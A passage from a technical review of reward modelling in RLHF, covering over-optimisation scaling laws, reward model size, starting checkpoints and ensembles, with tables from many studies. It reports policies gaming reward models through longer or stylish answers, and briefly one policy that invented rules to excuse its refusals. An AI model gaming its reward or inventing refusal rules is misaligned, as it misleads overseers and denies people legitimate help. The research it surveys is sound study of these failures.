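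|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Lowering $\beta$ by a quarter lets the policy move more than twice as far, as measured by $d$, before its quality peaks, and raises that peak by about 70%. A policy trained to $d = 10.3$ against the reward model with the higher $\beta$ loses more than half of its peak gain, and by $d = 12.2$ it is no better than the starting model.

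Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The RL formula is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right at the very start of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 win rates are used as a proxy for true quality. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithmic term.

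The same pattern appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rewards from written grading criteria and tested them on a different benchmark. In one medical run, the independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

### What changed with size

For RL, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Larger reward models therefore led to a later and higher peak, as in the invented example. In best-of-N, both coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, and $\beta$ again fell.

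They connect the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed around zero. The expected true reward of an answer that scores $c$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The policy's true reward therefore rises less than its score, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. This noise lowers $\alpha$ but cannot make quality fall.

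A fall in the true reward requires another cause, such as reward model errors that grow as the policy's answers become less like the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than people would want. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to errors of this kind and read its decline with reward model size as a sign that larger reward models are more robust.

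More preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the final quality, whereas four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies a formula for the effect of data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

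$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

A developer should therefore let the policy move further when the amount of data, $M$, is larger, but only in proportion to $\log M$. The experiments raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The peak in true reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely for reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so the formula still needs to be tested in RL.

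Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiment. When they replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, the larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level. Its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its score and its true quality was about the same. This suggests that a larger policy does not need a larger reward model. But the experiment used only two policy sizes, and the team warned that its models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Later policies can do something close to this; in Liu and colleagues' experiment, for example, one invented rules to excuse its refusals.

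### Early practice and mixed results

Two of the first large RLHF projects reached different conclusions about reward model size. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, partly because larger ones were less stable to train. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have reached a lower loss, but PPO would have required much more compute, and in preliminary experiments the smaller model trained equally strong policies.

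In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers found that larger reward models had an advantage. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, first against a 52-billion-parameter reward model and then against reward models matching each policy's size. They scored the results with another 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on separate comparisons. The policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly.

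The researchers did not consider these tests conclusive, because the two sets of reward models could make the same mistakes. The evaluator was the same size as the larger reward model, so it might have shared more of that model's errors. Nearly all the comparisons involved answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small policies' answers were unfamiliar to the reward models, and some runs with these policies became unstable.

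Anthropic's remedy for over-optimisation was to collect new comparisons of the latest policies' answers and retrain the reward model. The RL formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward ends up $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round, assuming the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. In the invented example with $\beta$ at 0.4, splitting the training up to $d = 4.5$ into two rounds would raise the true reward from 1.8 to about 3.0, almost as much as lowering $\beta$ to 0.3. Anthropic tested the effect of newer data directly by training reward models on two datasets of equal size. Crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model had learned partly from newer models' answers.

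A later paper, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), found that a much larger reward model brought little benefit in PPO training. It used reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, trained on the same data, to improve a 13-billion-parameter policy. In best-of-16 sampling, the larger reward model raised the average benchmark score from 56.9 to 61.1. After PPO, the averages over a wider set of tests were 62.2 with the smaller model and 62.8 with the larger. Most of that difference came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

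The larger reward model had advantages that are not visible in this average. It was less sensitive to the training settings, worked well with a weaker KL penalty, and made better use of new prompts. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, the best policy trained against a 70-billion-parameter reward model reached 62% on the test, up from 46% before PPO. The 13-billion-parameter reward model did worse with mathematics prompts than with prompts from its own training data.

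*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) also found that the benefit of a larger reward model depends on the task. Policies trained with PPO against a 32-billion-parameter reward model did better on mathematics, science and coding tests than those trained against a 9-billion-parameter one, but clearly worse on AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark of general alignment.

### Four reward models and one policy

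In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent comparison while developing reasoning models at NVIDIA. They trained scalar reward models from Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, using the Bradley-Terry loss and a dataset of 82,000 preference pairs. Scores on RewardBench rose with model size: 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2.

The team then used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning policy with GRPO. The reward model received the final answer without the reasoning that led to it. The prompts came from the reward model's own training data, because unfamiliar prompts had often made training unstable. The team removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts, since programs can check those answers more reliably.

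The main measure was ArenaHard, with and without style control, a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. The policy trained against the 72-billion-parameter reward model scored highest, and its lead was clearest with style control. The policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter model scored much lower with style control than without it, so a good part of its unadjusted score came from style.

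During training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy also tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. A developer who looked only at the ordinary ArenaHard score could have mistaken some of this reward hacking for improvement.

The choice of reward model also affected skills that the training did not target. Accuracy on AIME25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, was about 3 points higher with the 72-billion-parameter reward model than with the 7-billion-parameter one. On coding benchmarks the difference was less than 1 point. The team found that RLHF generally helps reasoning by cutting repetition and wordiness, which leaves room for more useful steps within a fixed length. A reward model that encourages longer answers may reduce this benefit, though the team did not test that explanation.

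The difference on AIME25 is about one problem, and the team notes that RLHF adds variation to the results. The policy was also much smaller than the best reward model. The experiment gives good evidence that a small reward model can push a policy towards style over substance, but weaker evidence about how large a reward model needs to be.

### Keeping a run stable

Training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model was also prone to collapse. The team lists three steps that help:

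- The first is a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001.
- Averaging the loss within each answer gives every answer the same total weight. If the loss is instead an average over all tokens in the batch, an answer of 1,000 tokens has ten times the weight of one with 100 tokens. Averaging within answers helped stop large increases in length.
- Reward shaping limits the effect of extreme scores. It scales the scores within each group as GRPO does, then applies the tanh function, which squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1.

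For example, suppose eight answers score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 35. The gap between the top two answers is 29 times the gap between the second and third. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which leaves this ratio unchanged, but then applying tanh reduces it to about 12. The top answer still gets the highest reward, but a single faulty score has less influence on the update.

The table shows each run's best checkpoint before any collapse. The two reward models trained different policies here, so their scores are not comparable.

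| Reward model and policy | Training method | Step | ArenaHard | With style control | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, with a 7B policy | KL penalty, average over all tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7B, with a 7B policy | KL penalty, average within answers | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 7B, with a 7B policy | The same, plus reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72B, with an 8B policy | All three steps | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
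| 72B, with an 8B policy | None of the steps | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

With the small reward model, the measures extended useful training from 350 to 950 steps. All three runs had the KL penalty, so the gain came from the other two changes. Reward shaping added 400 steps and raised the ordinary ArenaHard score, but the style-controlled score and AIME25 accuracy fell slightly. The extra training seems to have improved the style of the policy's answers more than their content.

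With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of the steps, and the results were slightly better. The team concludes that large reward models do not need the steps. But the 8-billion-parameter policy was a different and much stronger model, which may also have made the run more stable.

### Judges that check answers

An experiment on a different task also favours larger judge models. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that answered questions about images and could zoom in on parts of them. When an answer did not match the reference exactly, an untrained Qwen2.5 judge decided whether the two meant the same thing. For judges of four sizes, the table shows the policy's accuracy on V* and HRbench, which test the perception of detail in high-resolution images.

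| Judge | V* | HRbench, 4K images | HRbench, 8K images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 69.1 | 69.6 | 63.0 |
| 7B | 80.1 | 73.1 | 68.0 |
| 14B | 85.9 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
| 32B | 88.0 | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| 72B | 90.1 | 76.9 | 74.0 |

Accuracy rose with every increase in judge size, with the largest gain between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues suggest that small judges give noisier rewards and miss subtle differences between answers. Their judges made yes-or-no decisions using a reference answer, so the result is weak evidence about over-optimisation on open-ended tasks.

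Other experiments suggest that the gains from using a larger judge often level off. In *DRT* (2026), which rewarded steps of reasoning, policies trained with judges of 14 billion parameters or more all came within 1 point of the one trained with a 235-billion-parameter judge, although larger judges led to shorter reasoning. In *RANGER* (2026), which trained a system to retrieve information, an 8-billion-parameter judge gave the most generous scores and produced a clearly worse policy than a 24-billion-parameter judge, but increasing the size to 128 billion added little more. For creative writing, however, Raychev and colleagues saw gains from answer-only judges up to 14 billion parameters, the largest they trained.

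### Accuracy, robustness or less noise

Larger reward models might help only because they are more accurate. Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. Their results for best-of-1,000 sampling weakly supported this. If the hypothesis holds in general, a developer could replace a large reward model with a smaller one trained on more data. The NVIDIA experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of accuracy, because the larger reward models were also more accurate. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in RewardBench scores above 90 matter less than how easily a policy can exploit the reward model.

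The changes in answer length support an explanation based on robustness. A reward model that relies on length may rank ordinary test pairs well, since longer answers are often better, and fail only when the policy starts to write answers of unusual length. The study of DPO and similar methods found a related effect, with smaller models relying more on simple features such as length when they moved beyond their training data. In those methods the policy is also the implicit reward model, so the two are the same size.

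However, size does not guarantee robustness. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias in RLHF, found that 13-billion-parameter reward models were only slightly more accurate than smaller ones, and concluded that size was not the main bottleneck. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight scalar reward models on pairs of answers, one of which was designed to exploit common weaknesses. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse in most categories than several smaller ones, including one with 3 billion parameters. These models came from different developers and were trained on different data, which may matter more than size.

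Noise is harder to assess because neither Wang and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues measured it directly, for example by rewording answers without changing their meaning and comparing the scores. Both teams describe the rewards from smaller models as noisier. Runs lasted longer with reward shaping, which fits the idea that extreme scores cause instability. But random errors should largely average out over many answers, whereas a policy can exploit the reward model's preference for longer answers on every prompt. This may be why reward shaping kept the 7-billion-parameter run going without improving its score under style control.

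## The checkpoint from which the reward model starts

According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), reward models usually start from the supervised fine-tuned model, which is also where the policy begins reinforcement learning. A developer can instead start from a later checkpoint of the same model, taken after preference training or reinforcement learning, or from a different model. A finished reward model downloaded from a leaderboard probably started from a different model.

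### Seventeen reward models and one policy

*RewardBench 2*, from a team led by the Allen Institute for AI, tests this choice most directly. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most domains, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The team used PPO to train the same policy against 17 reward models to see whether a high score predicts a better policy.

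All the models descend from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Meta trained it further to produce Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Allen Institute trained the same pretrained model with its Tulu 3 recipe, which consists of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and reinforcement learning (RL), and released a checkpoint after each stage. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, and the reward models started from Tulu SFT, Tulu RL or Llama Instruct.

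The team trained the reward models on two sets of preferences. The Tulu set has 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, and the team also used its prompts for PPO. The other set, from the developer Skywork, has 80,000 pairs from existing datasets. The team trained three reward models on deliberately flipped preferences to provide bad examples for comparison.

The policy's score is its average over nine tasks at the best checkpoint of the run. Its average was 54.1 at the start of the run. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which was trained on the Tulu preferences without a separate reward model, scores 60.3.

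| Reward model started from | Preference data | Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT or Tulu RL | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, with flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

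For the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark score hardly predicted how well the trained policy would do. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, while the one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8. The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of all 17, yet the top scorer only raised the policy's score from 54.1 to 54.5. A reward model trained on flipped preferences did better, with a policy score of 56.4.

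Some of the reward models had the same training data, learning rate and number of epochs, and differed only in their starting checkpoint. Among those trained on the Tulu data, one built on Llama Instruct produced a policy that scored 56.4, while two built on Tulu SFT produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. Among those trained on both datasets, the policies scored 54.5 and 55.8 with the two built on Llama Instruct, and 60.4 with the one built on Tulu SFT. Reward models with identical settings produced policies up to 1.3 points apart, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 3 to 6 points.

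The evidence on preference data is weaker. A matched reward model trained only on Skywork data produced a policy that scored 58.5, 1 to 2 points below its Tulu-trained counterparts. The team attributes this to the mismatch between the Skywork prompts and the PPO prompts. But the difference could also arise because the Skywork set is much smaller, or because the Tulu set includes answers generated by Tulu SFT.

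Starting the reward model from a later stage of the same model seems to make no difference to the policy. Policies trained with the two reward models built on Tulu RL scored 59.8 and 59.9, well within the range for those built on Tulu SFT.

### A different ranking in best-of-N

The team also tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets, which covered skills such as mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. Benchmark scores predicted performance well here, with a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's score on the benchmark and the average quality of the answers it picked.

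Of the 17 reward models, those built on Llama Instruct did best in best-of-N sampling, even though the answers came from the same Tulu model that they failed to improve through PPO. They evidently scored that model's better answers higher, so their failure in PPO must have another cause. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data did worse than their benchmark scores would suggest, as they had in PPO.

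The correlation may be weaker for strong policies. The team tried using better models to generate the answers, but too many of the 16 answers were correct, so the reward models had few wrong ones to distinguish from them.

### What could explain the gap

The team used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, so all 17 shared the policy's pretrained base, and the study compares two branches of one family, with no reward models from others such as Qwen or Gemma. It also used a single policy. If Llama Instruct were the policy and did better with reward models built on Llama Instruct, that would show that a shared origin is what matters. If it did better with Tulu-based reward models instead, those built on Llama Instruct might be worse for PPO in general.

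The cause of the gap is unknown. A collapse late in training can't explain it, because the scores come from each run's best checkpoint. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't remove the gap either. But that change weakened the KL penalty, and the Llama-based reward models may have spread their scores more widely and so needed a stronger one.

PPO's value model may be responsible. If it starts from the reward model's weights, as in InstructGPT, then training the reward model from another checkpoint also changes the value model, which may be less suited to the policy's text. Best-of-N has no value model, which would explain why it was unaffected. Repeating the experiment with GRPO or RLOO, which also have no value model, would test this.

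Reward models also tend to favour text from their own base model. The team had them rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers slightly higher than other reward models did, and the same was true of Llama and Qwen. The pattern held among reward models trained on the same preference data. A Llama-based reward model might therefore reward the policy for sounding like Llama Instruct, which would not help on the nine tasks. Judges that write their verdicts show this bias less consistently. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three did neither.

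A more speculative explanation is that scores carry information that only a closely related model can pick up. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model in training can pick up a judge's hidden preference from scores alone, even when the scored text has no apparent connection to that preference. It detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that models can pick up preferences from an unrelated model's text or token probabilities, so a shared origin is not always necessary. These experiments tested only hidden preferences, so a similar effect on the policy's general ability is still a guess.

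Unfamiliar prompts are a plausible cause of the Skywork-only reward models' results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted policy improvement much less well than accuracy on prompts like those used in training did. There may also be no choice that works well in every case, since *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that different starting policies can need different reward models.

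### Reward models from other families

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), Dou, Liu and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They used PPO to train four policies against existing reward models from several families. The table shows the change in each policy's average score over 20 benchmarks.

| Policy | InternLM2 reward model, 7B | InternLM2 reward model, 20B | Skywork, built on Llama, 8B | Skywork, built on Gemma, 27B |
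|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.7 | +0.3 | +1.9 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.2 | +0.8 | +1.6 | +2.2 |

The Llama-based reward model improved the Qwen policies about as much as the Llama policy, so a reward model from a different family than the policy can be useful. Sharing a family may still help. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model nearly matched the Llama-based one on the InternLM policy, but fell 1.2 to 2.1 points behind it on the other three. The Llama-based reward model showed little sign of a similar advantage on the Llama policy. The reward models also differ in size and training data, so this comparison can't establish whether sharing a family helps.

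Dou and colleagues were mainly interested in a new way to prepare the starting checkpoint. Before preference training, they gave a pretrained InternLM2.5 model an extra stage in which it learned to tell whether two answers came from the same language model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2) - r(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

where one language model wrote both $a_1$ and $a_2$, and another wrote $b$. This stage needs no human labels, because the developer knows which model wrote each answer. The reward model then learns from human rankings. During policy training, it scores each answer by comparing it with a reference answer.

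To isolate the effect of the extra stage, the team trained the same reward models without it. These still did well on preference tests but produced worse policies. The InternLM3 policy's average fell from 62.6 to 59.5 with a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model, and from 63.2 to 60.8 with a 7-billion-parameter one. This is good evidence that the starting checkpoint affects the policy in ways that preference tests can miss, though the team made this comparison with only one policy.

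### Strengths inherited from the base model

The base model also affects which kinds of answers a reward model judges well. *RewardBench 2* trained reward models from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same combined preference data. Their overall scores were almost equal, at 73.3 and 72.8, but the Qwen-based model scored 71.6 on mathematics and the Llama-based one 61.7. A reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 69.9 on mathematics. On safety, the smaller Llama-based model scored 89.6 and the Qwen-based one 79.8.

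Much of Qwen's advantage in mathematics seems to come from pretraining. When reward models were built on the two pretrained models, before any instruction training, the Qwen-based one scored 68.3 on mathematics and the other scored 61.2. None of the 17 PPO runs used a Qwen-based reward model, so the study doesn't show whether this advantage would carry over to a policy trained with one.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters as starting points. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best model of similar size raised the reward model's score on the original RewardBench by 3% to 14%. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families did consistently well.

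Ahrabian and colleagues also compared training stages. A reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9. Starting from the Tulu SFT checkpoint instead gave 84.2, but the score fell to 81.6 with the DPO checkpoint and 80.2 with the final RL checkpoint. *RewardBench 2* shows no such decline, with scores of 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7 for the same three stages. Ahrabian and colleagues used a small preference dataset, and the larger one in *RewardBench 2* may have made up for differences between the checkpoints.

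### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models also inherit preferences from their pretrained base models that nobody chose. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". An earlier study had found the same contrast in two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences. The Llama model scored "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma model scored "Love" highest.

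The difference was already present in the pretrained language models, which assigned different probabilities to the two groups of words. To see whether preference training removes it, Christian and colleagues trained small Llama- and Gemma-based reward models on identical data. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. The gap between Llama and Gemma mostly closed only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen favoured relationship words even more strongly than those built on Gemma, and 100,000 pairs did not close that gap.

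In theory, even a small bias could have a large effect on a policy. With $\beta$ at 0.05, an undeserved advantage of 0.1 in score would eventually multiply an answer's odds by about 7. But scores for single words may only weakly predict scores for full answers. Christian and colleagues did not train a policy, so they did not measure how much of the bias a policy would pick up.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied the effect of the policy's base model rather than the reward model's. They trained Qwen and Llama policies with PPO and DPO on two preference datasets. They then asked each policy what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake, and estimated how the policy weighed honesty against kindness. Differences between the Qwen and Llama policies persisted throughout training,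 and the base model seemed to matter more than the preference data or the algorithm.

All the PPO runs used the same Llama-based reward model, ArmoRM. On most measures, this did not make the Qwen policies resemble the Llama ones. The exception was the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to convey, where PPO brought all four policies to a similar value and DPO did not. The shared reward model might have caused this, but so might some other difference between PPO and DPO.

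*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* shows that a judge's preference can pass to a policy through the judge's scores, but its judges scored text by the probability they assigned to it, which ordinary reward models do not do. A direct test for ordinary reward models would train copies of one policy separately against a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model, both trained on the same preference data, and then compare the values expressed in the copies' answers.

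### Reusing the recipe

*RewardBench 2* advises developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the finished checkpoint. Of the 17 reward models in its experiment, the top-scoring one started from Llama Instruct and was trained on both preference datasets. The resulting policy scored 54.5. When the same recipe was applied to Tulu SFT, the policy scored 60.4.

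The evidence against starting a reward model from another model's checkpoint is stronger than the evidence for copying the top recipe. Reward models trained from Tulu checkpoints on the Tulu data alone produced equally good policies, despite much lower benchmark scores. The weaker results with Skywork data also suggest that a recipe can fail to transfer, so a developer should include preference data that covers the policy's own prompts.

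The advice also rests on PPO runs with one 8-billion-parameter policy, and results from Dou and colleagues show that a finished reward model from another family can still help. A developer without the data to train a new reward model could reasonably try an existing one, as long as a short training run confirms that the policy improves. The advice is unnecessary for best-of-N, because the highest-scoring checkpoints worked well as they were.

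## Combining several reward models

Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs from the same checkpoint will differ, because the order of the data and the starting weights of the output layer are random. They tend to agree on answers that resemble their training data and disagree on those that don't. A developer can use this by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and combining their scores. When the models disagree about an answer, at least one of them must be wrong, so the developer can treat disagreement as a sign that the scores may be unreliable.

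In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google measured how much such models disagree. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. On held-out pairs of summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

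The reward models agreed much less about which of a policy's summaries was best. Given 16 summaries of the same post, two models with the same pretraining seed picked the same one 57% of the time, and two with different seeds only 40%. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining seed gave that choice an average of 2.63, and models with different seeds gave it 2.35. Models with the same pretraining seed therefore share some of their overestimation. Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, and it grew most when the KL penalty was weak.

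Anthropic trained two reward models on separate halves of its data, but both started from base models with the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the gap between the two models' scores may therefore understate reward hacking.

### Turning several scores into one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ that $k$ reward models give to an answer:

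$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalised}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

The last rule subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the developer chooses. Suppose three reward models score two answers, and $\lambda$ is 0.5:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
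|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **3.0** | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | **2.3** | **2.49** |

The mean ranks A above B because of one very high score, while the other two rules rank B first. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the penalised score of A rises to 2.8, which puts A first under that rule too. The cautious rules protect the policy if Model 1 is overrating A, but they hold it back if A is excellent and only Model 1 has learned to detect that.

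The benefit of averaging has an exact size. If $r^*$ is the true reward of an answer, then

$$\big(R_{\text{mean}} - r^*\big)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - r^*\big)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

If A's true value is 2, the three squared errors are 9, 0 and 0, which average 3. The variance of the scores is 2, so the squared error of their mean is 3 − 2 = 1. In general, averaging the scores reduces the squared error, relative to the members' average, by exactly the variance of the scores, so it doesn't help when every member makes the same error.

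The methods above assume that the members' scores share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not provide. One member might score every answer to a prompt around 10 while the others score them around 0. The worst-case rule would then never use that member's scores, and the variance would mostly reflect an arbitrary offset. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training loss, proportional to $\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2$, which pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The mean is less sensitive to such offsets because GRPO and RLOO cancel them.

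### The first evidence from trained policies

Coste and colleagues adapted the design that Gao and colleagues used to study over-optimisation. Their reference evaluator, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds, then used them to optimise a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

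Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final true reward in best-of-12,500 sampling by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. The worst-case and penalised rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty, for which a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's final quality. In the noisy runs, the variance among the members' scores rose by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards answers that some members scored too highly.

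Ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five, and clearly better than ensembles of three. Ensembles still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly the size of the policy, so in this setting they added to the benefit of larger reward models.

### Members with different pretraining

The members of that ensemble all started from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether different pretraining helps, using human preference data instead of an evaluator's labels. They trained policies with PPO against single reward models, against five models with the same pretraining seed, and against five with different pretraining seeds. An 11-billion-parameter-class T5 model, T5-XXL, served as the reference evaluator. These are its average scores for policies trained against the mean, under a weak KL penalty:

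| Task and reward model size | Single model | Five, same pretraining seed | Five, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, 220M | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| Summarisation, 770M | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| Summarisation, 3B | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| Helpful dialogue, 220M | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| Helpful dialogue, 770M | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| Helpful dialogue, 3B | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |

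Ensembles performed best in every comparison, and using different pretraining seeds helped most when the reward models were small. At 3 billion parameters, ensembles with and without different pretraining seeds performed almost equally on summarisation, except when the team used the median score, which left a gap of about 0.2.

The table also allows a rough comparison between an ensemble and a larger reward model. Five 770-million-parameter models have 3.9 billion parameters in total, somewhat more than a single 3-billion-parameter model. The ensemble with different pretraining seeds produced a better summarisation policy than the larger model (2.04 against 1.73) and an almost equal dialogue policy (2.29 against 2.32). In best-of-N sampling, their win rates were within about 1 percentage point of each other on both tasks.

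The choice of combination rule mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on summarisation. Cautious rules seem to help when the individual reward models are unreliable, either because they are small or because their training labels are noisy.

The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. The team checked the 3-billion-parameter results with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. PaLM 2 also favoured the ensembles, but its evaluations showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point.

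### Errors that every member shares

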